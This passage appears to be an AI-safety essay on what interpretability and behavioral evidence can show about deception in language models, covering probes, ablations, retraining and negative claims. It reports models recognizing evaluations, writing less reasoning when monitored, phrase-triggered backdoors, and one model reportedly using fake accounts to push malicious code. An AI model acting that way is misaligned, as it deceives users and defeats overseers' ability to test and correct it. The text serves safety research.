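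The model's written reasoning has also been a useful signal. In 2025, Smith and colleagues said that models reliably wrote down their intention to deceive, because they struggled to carry out complicated plans otherwise. That is probably less true now. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report published by AISI in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. It has become harder to assume that a complicated plan will appear in writing, although planning a lie is not the same as solving a math problem.

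When a detector and a label disagree, either could be wrong. To help find out which, researchers can vary what the listener knows in a sample of these cases. If the detector does not flag a transcript labelled deceptive, and the model keeps making the same statement to a listener who already knows the truth, the label is more likely than the detector to be wrong.

### Removing a component stops it

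A behavioral definition based on an intervention test is enough for this claim. If a developer wants to release the model without the component, it hardly matters how the component worked, as long as the deception stops and the model remains useful. Good evidence would compare the rate of deception with the component intact, with it removed, and with random components removed instead. It would include settings that weren't used to choose the component. The researchers should also check that the model still writes sensible answers, because a model that writes gibberish would also show less deception.

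Huan and colleagues found attention heads whose removal stops a model from lying when prompted to. The experiment tested only this kind of deception, and the same heads may have no role when a model lies without being prompted to.

Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to show how much a result like this can support. Their example is refusal:

- **Association.** If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.
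- **Intervention.** If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
- **Counterfactual.** After a model has complied with a harmful request, one can ask which change in its activations would have made it refuse that request.

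After an incident, people usually want to know the counterfactual, which is whether the model would still have deceived without a particular component. They can't get that from an average effect. Suppose a model deceives on 60 of 100 prompts, and on 30 after a researcher removes a component. The removal may have stopped 30 deceptions and caused none, or stopped 45 and caused 15. The average effect is the same in both cases, but in the second the component was keeping the model honest on 15 prompts.

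Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a simple removal, because the researcher can rerun the same prompt without the component and look at the answer. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, the researcher also has to decide what else to hold fixed. If backup components react to the removal, the model may still deceive, even though it might have been honest with the backups held at their usual outputs. Both results are correct, but they measure different effects of the removal. A developer who wants to release the altered model needs the result with the backups free to react, since nobody will hold them fixed in ordinary use.

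If zeroing a component stops the deception but mean ablation doesn't, the abnormal value of zero may have caused the change, or the component's average output may be enough for the model to deceive. Testing whether zeroing also disrupts unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Retraining has removed the disposition

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a model can be disposed to deceive people in situations that no test has covered. A safety claim about this disposition therefore needs a functional definition that states the conditions. A lower rate of deception on a fixed set of tests is evidence for the claim only if the tests resemble those conditions.

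Models trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt are a simple example. They look well behaved on every test without the phrase. A model can also behave well only when it detects signs of a test, and then the tests never include the situations in which it misbehaves.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers can't yet guarantee their systems will always behave as intended, so people need to be able to follow what the systems do in use. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew about a monitor.

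A made-up model shows how much this can weaken the evidence. After retraining, it never deceives when it thinks it is in a test, but it still deceives in 10% of the episodes that it takes for real. If it takes every test for real, the chance that it gets through 100 episodes without deceiving anyone is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

so a clean record would be strong evidence that the disposition is gone. If it recognizes 96% of the tests, it deceives in only 10% of the remaining 4%, and the chance is

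(1 − 0.1 × 0.04)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

A model that still has the disposition would now probably produce a clean record. The evaluators would need about 2,600 episodes to get evidence as strong as that from 100 tests the model did not recognize. If the model recognized every test, no number of episodes would provide that evidence.

Mythos 5.2 isn't necessarily like this, because a model can consider whether it is in a test and then behave as it would have anyway. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) stresses this distinction. Anthropic inspected the model's internal states during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved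 or worsened the behavior, or by how much.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Running the same test more often wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both explanations predict the same good behavior.

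Reducing the model's awareness of being tested would be more informative. When researchers did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more often. If a retrained model behaves equally well with that awareness reduced, that supports the claim that the disposition is gone, provided the intervention didn't change anything else. Records of the model's behavior in ordinary use would help too, though people may not notice successful deception.

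Internal tests can also give a different result from behavioral tests. The heads that Pandey studied largely survived training that made models less sycophantic, and training that removed a disposition to deceive could likewise leave components intact. A surviving component is evidence of a remaining disposition only if the component's function was to produce the deception.

### The model has no mechanism for deception

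A claim that a model has no mechanism for deception needs a mechanistic definition broad enough to cover every way a network could deceive. This is the hardest of the five claims to support, because the other four concern a particular setting, signal, component or disposition. A single example of deception would disprove it, but it can't be proved by example.

Taken literally, the claim is probably false of any capable model. A model that can write dialogue for a con artist probably has most of the parts needed for deception, since these also have honest uses. A developer could instead claim that nothing in the model combines these parts to mislead its users, but that would be much harder to check than whether a certain feature exists.

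Different forms of deception may also share no mechanism. Smith and colleagues expect simpler forms, such as trained reflexes, to rely on separate mechanisms by default. If so, a search for a single deception feature could fail even if the network often misled people.

How much a failed search proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a mechanism for deception. The search never raises a false alarm, and finds a mechanism with probability s if there is one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a mechanism is

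(1 − s) / (2 − s)

If s is 0.9, this is about 9%. If s is 0.2, it is 44%, so the search has hardly changed anything.

To estimate s, researchers can train copies of a model to deceive and count how often their search finds the mechanism responsible. But Smith and colleagues doubt that such training reliably produces strategic deception, since it may only teach the model to give false answers in response to a cue. A search that finds the mechanism in nine out of ten of these copies could still miss it in a model that works out for itself when a lie would be useful. The shortage of clear examples is therefore a problem for this claim too, because without them nobody can measure how well the search finds the kind of deception that worries people most.

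Negative results from several different tests, even taken together, don't rule out deception. A model may tell no lies during testing because it recognizes the tests, a feature labeled as deception may stay inactive because the label is wrong, and ablating a component may have no effect because other components compensate. All three explanations can be true at once. If even one test does find deception, that seriously weakens the claim that the model has no mechanism for it, unless the result is a false positive.

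### Writing out "contains a deception circuit"

Joshi and colleagues list common gaps between what a claim implies and what the evidence covers. Applied to deception, some of them look like this:

| A reader may understand | The evidence may cover only |
|---|---|
| This is the deception circuit. | This circuit affects the behavior, and others may do so too. |
| The model represents deception here and uses it. | A probe can detect deceptive examples from these activations. |
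| The model has a variable for honesty. | Adding this direction changes how often the model lies, but the direction may mix several concepts. |
| These heads produce deception. | Changing these heads affects deception on the tested prompts. |

"The model contains a deception circuit" invites all the readings on the left. The claim becomes easier to judge if it specifies the test, the inputs, the intervention and the scope. For the heads that Huan and colleagues found, it might read:

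When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is instructed to answer falsely, setting 12 of its 1,024 attention heads to zero reduces its rate of false answers to about its ordinary error rate. The heads were selected by searching for this effect on questions that the model almost always answers correctly when it isn't instructed to lie. The result covers only instructed lies on such questions, and it doesn't show how the heads contribute to them.

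For Pandey's heads in Gemma-2-2B, the same four details lead to a very different claim:

In Gemma-2-2B, the average output of thirteen attention heads differs between true and false statements, and between users who are right and wrong about trivia. Setting these heads to zero makes the model agree with 81% of wrong users, up from 28%. The result covers agreement with a user's stated answer, and the heads' effect has the opposite sign in Qwen3-8B.

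Nobody reading these two descriptions would think the researchers had found the same thing. Neither uses the word "deception", because neither experiment tested whether the model was trying to mislead someone.

A negative claim can be written the same way. Suppose a developer plants deceptive behavior in ten copies of a model and a search finds the mechanism in eight of them. Instead of announcing that the original has no mechanism for deception, the developer could report:

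> We searched this model for components whose removal reduces false statements in 12 settings where lying would help it reach its goal, and found none. The same search found eight of ten mechanisms that we had planted in copies of the model by training the copies to lie in response to a cue. We don't know how often it would find a mechanism that developed in some other way.
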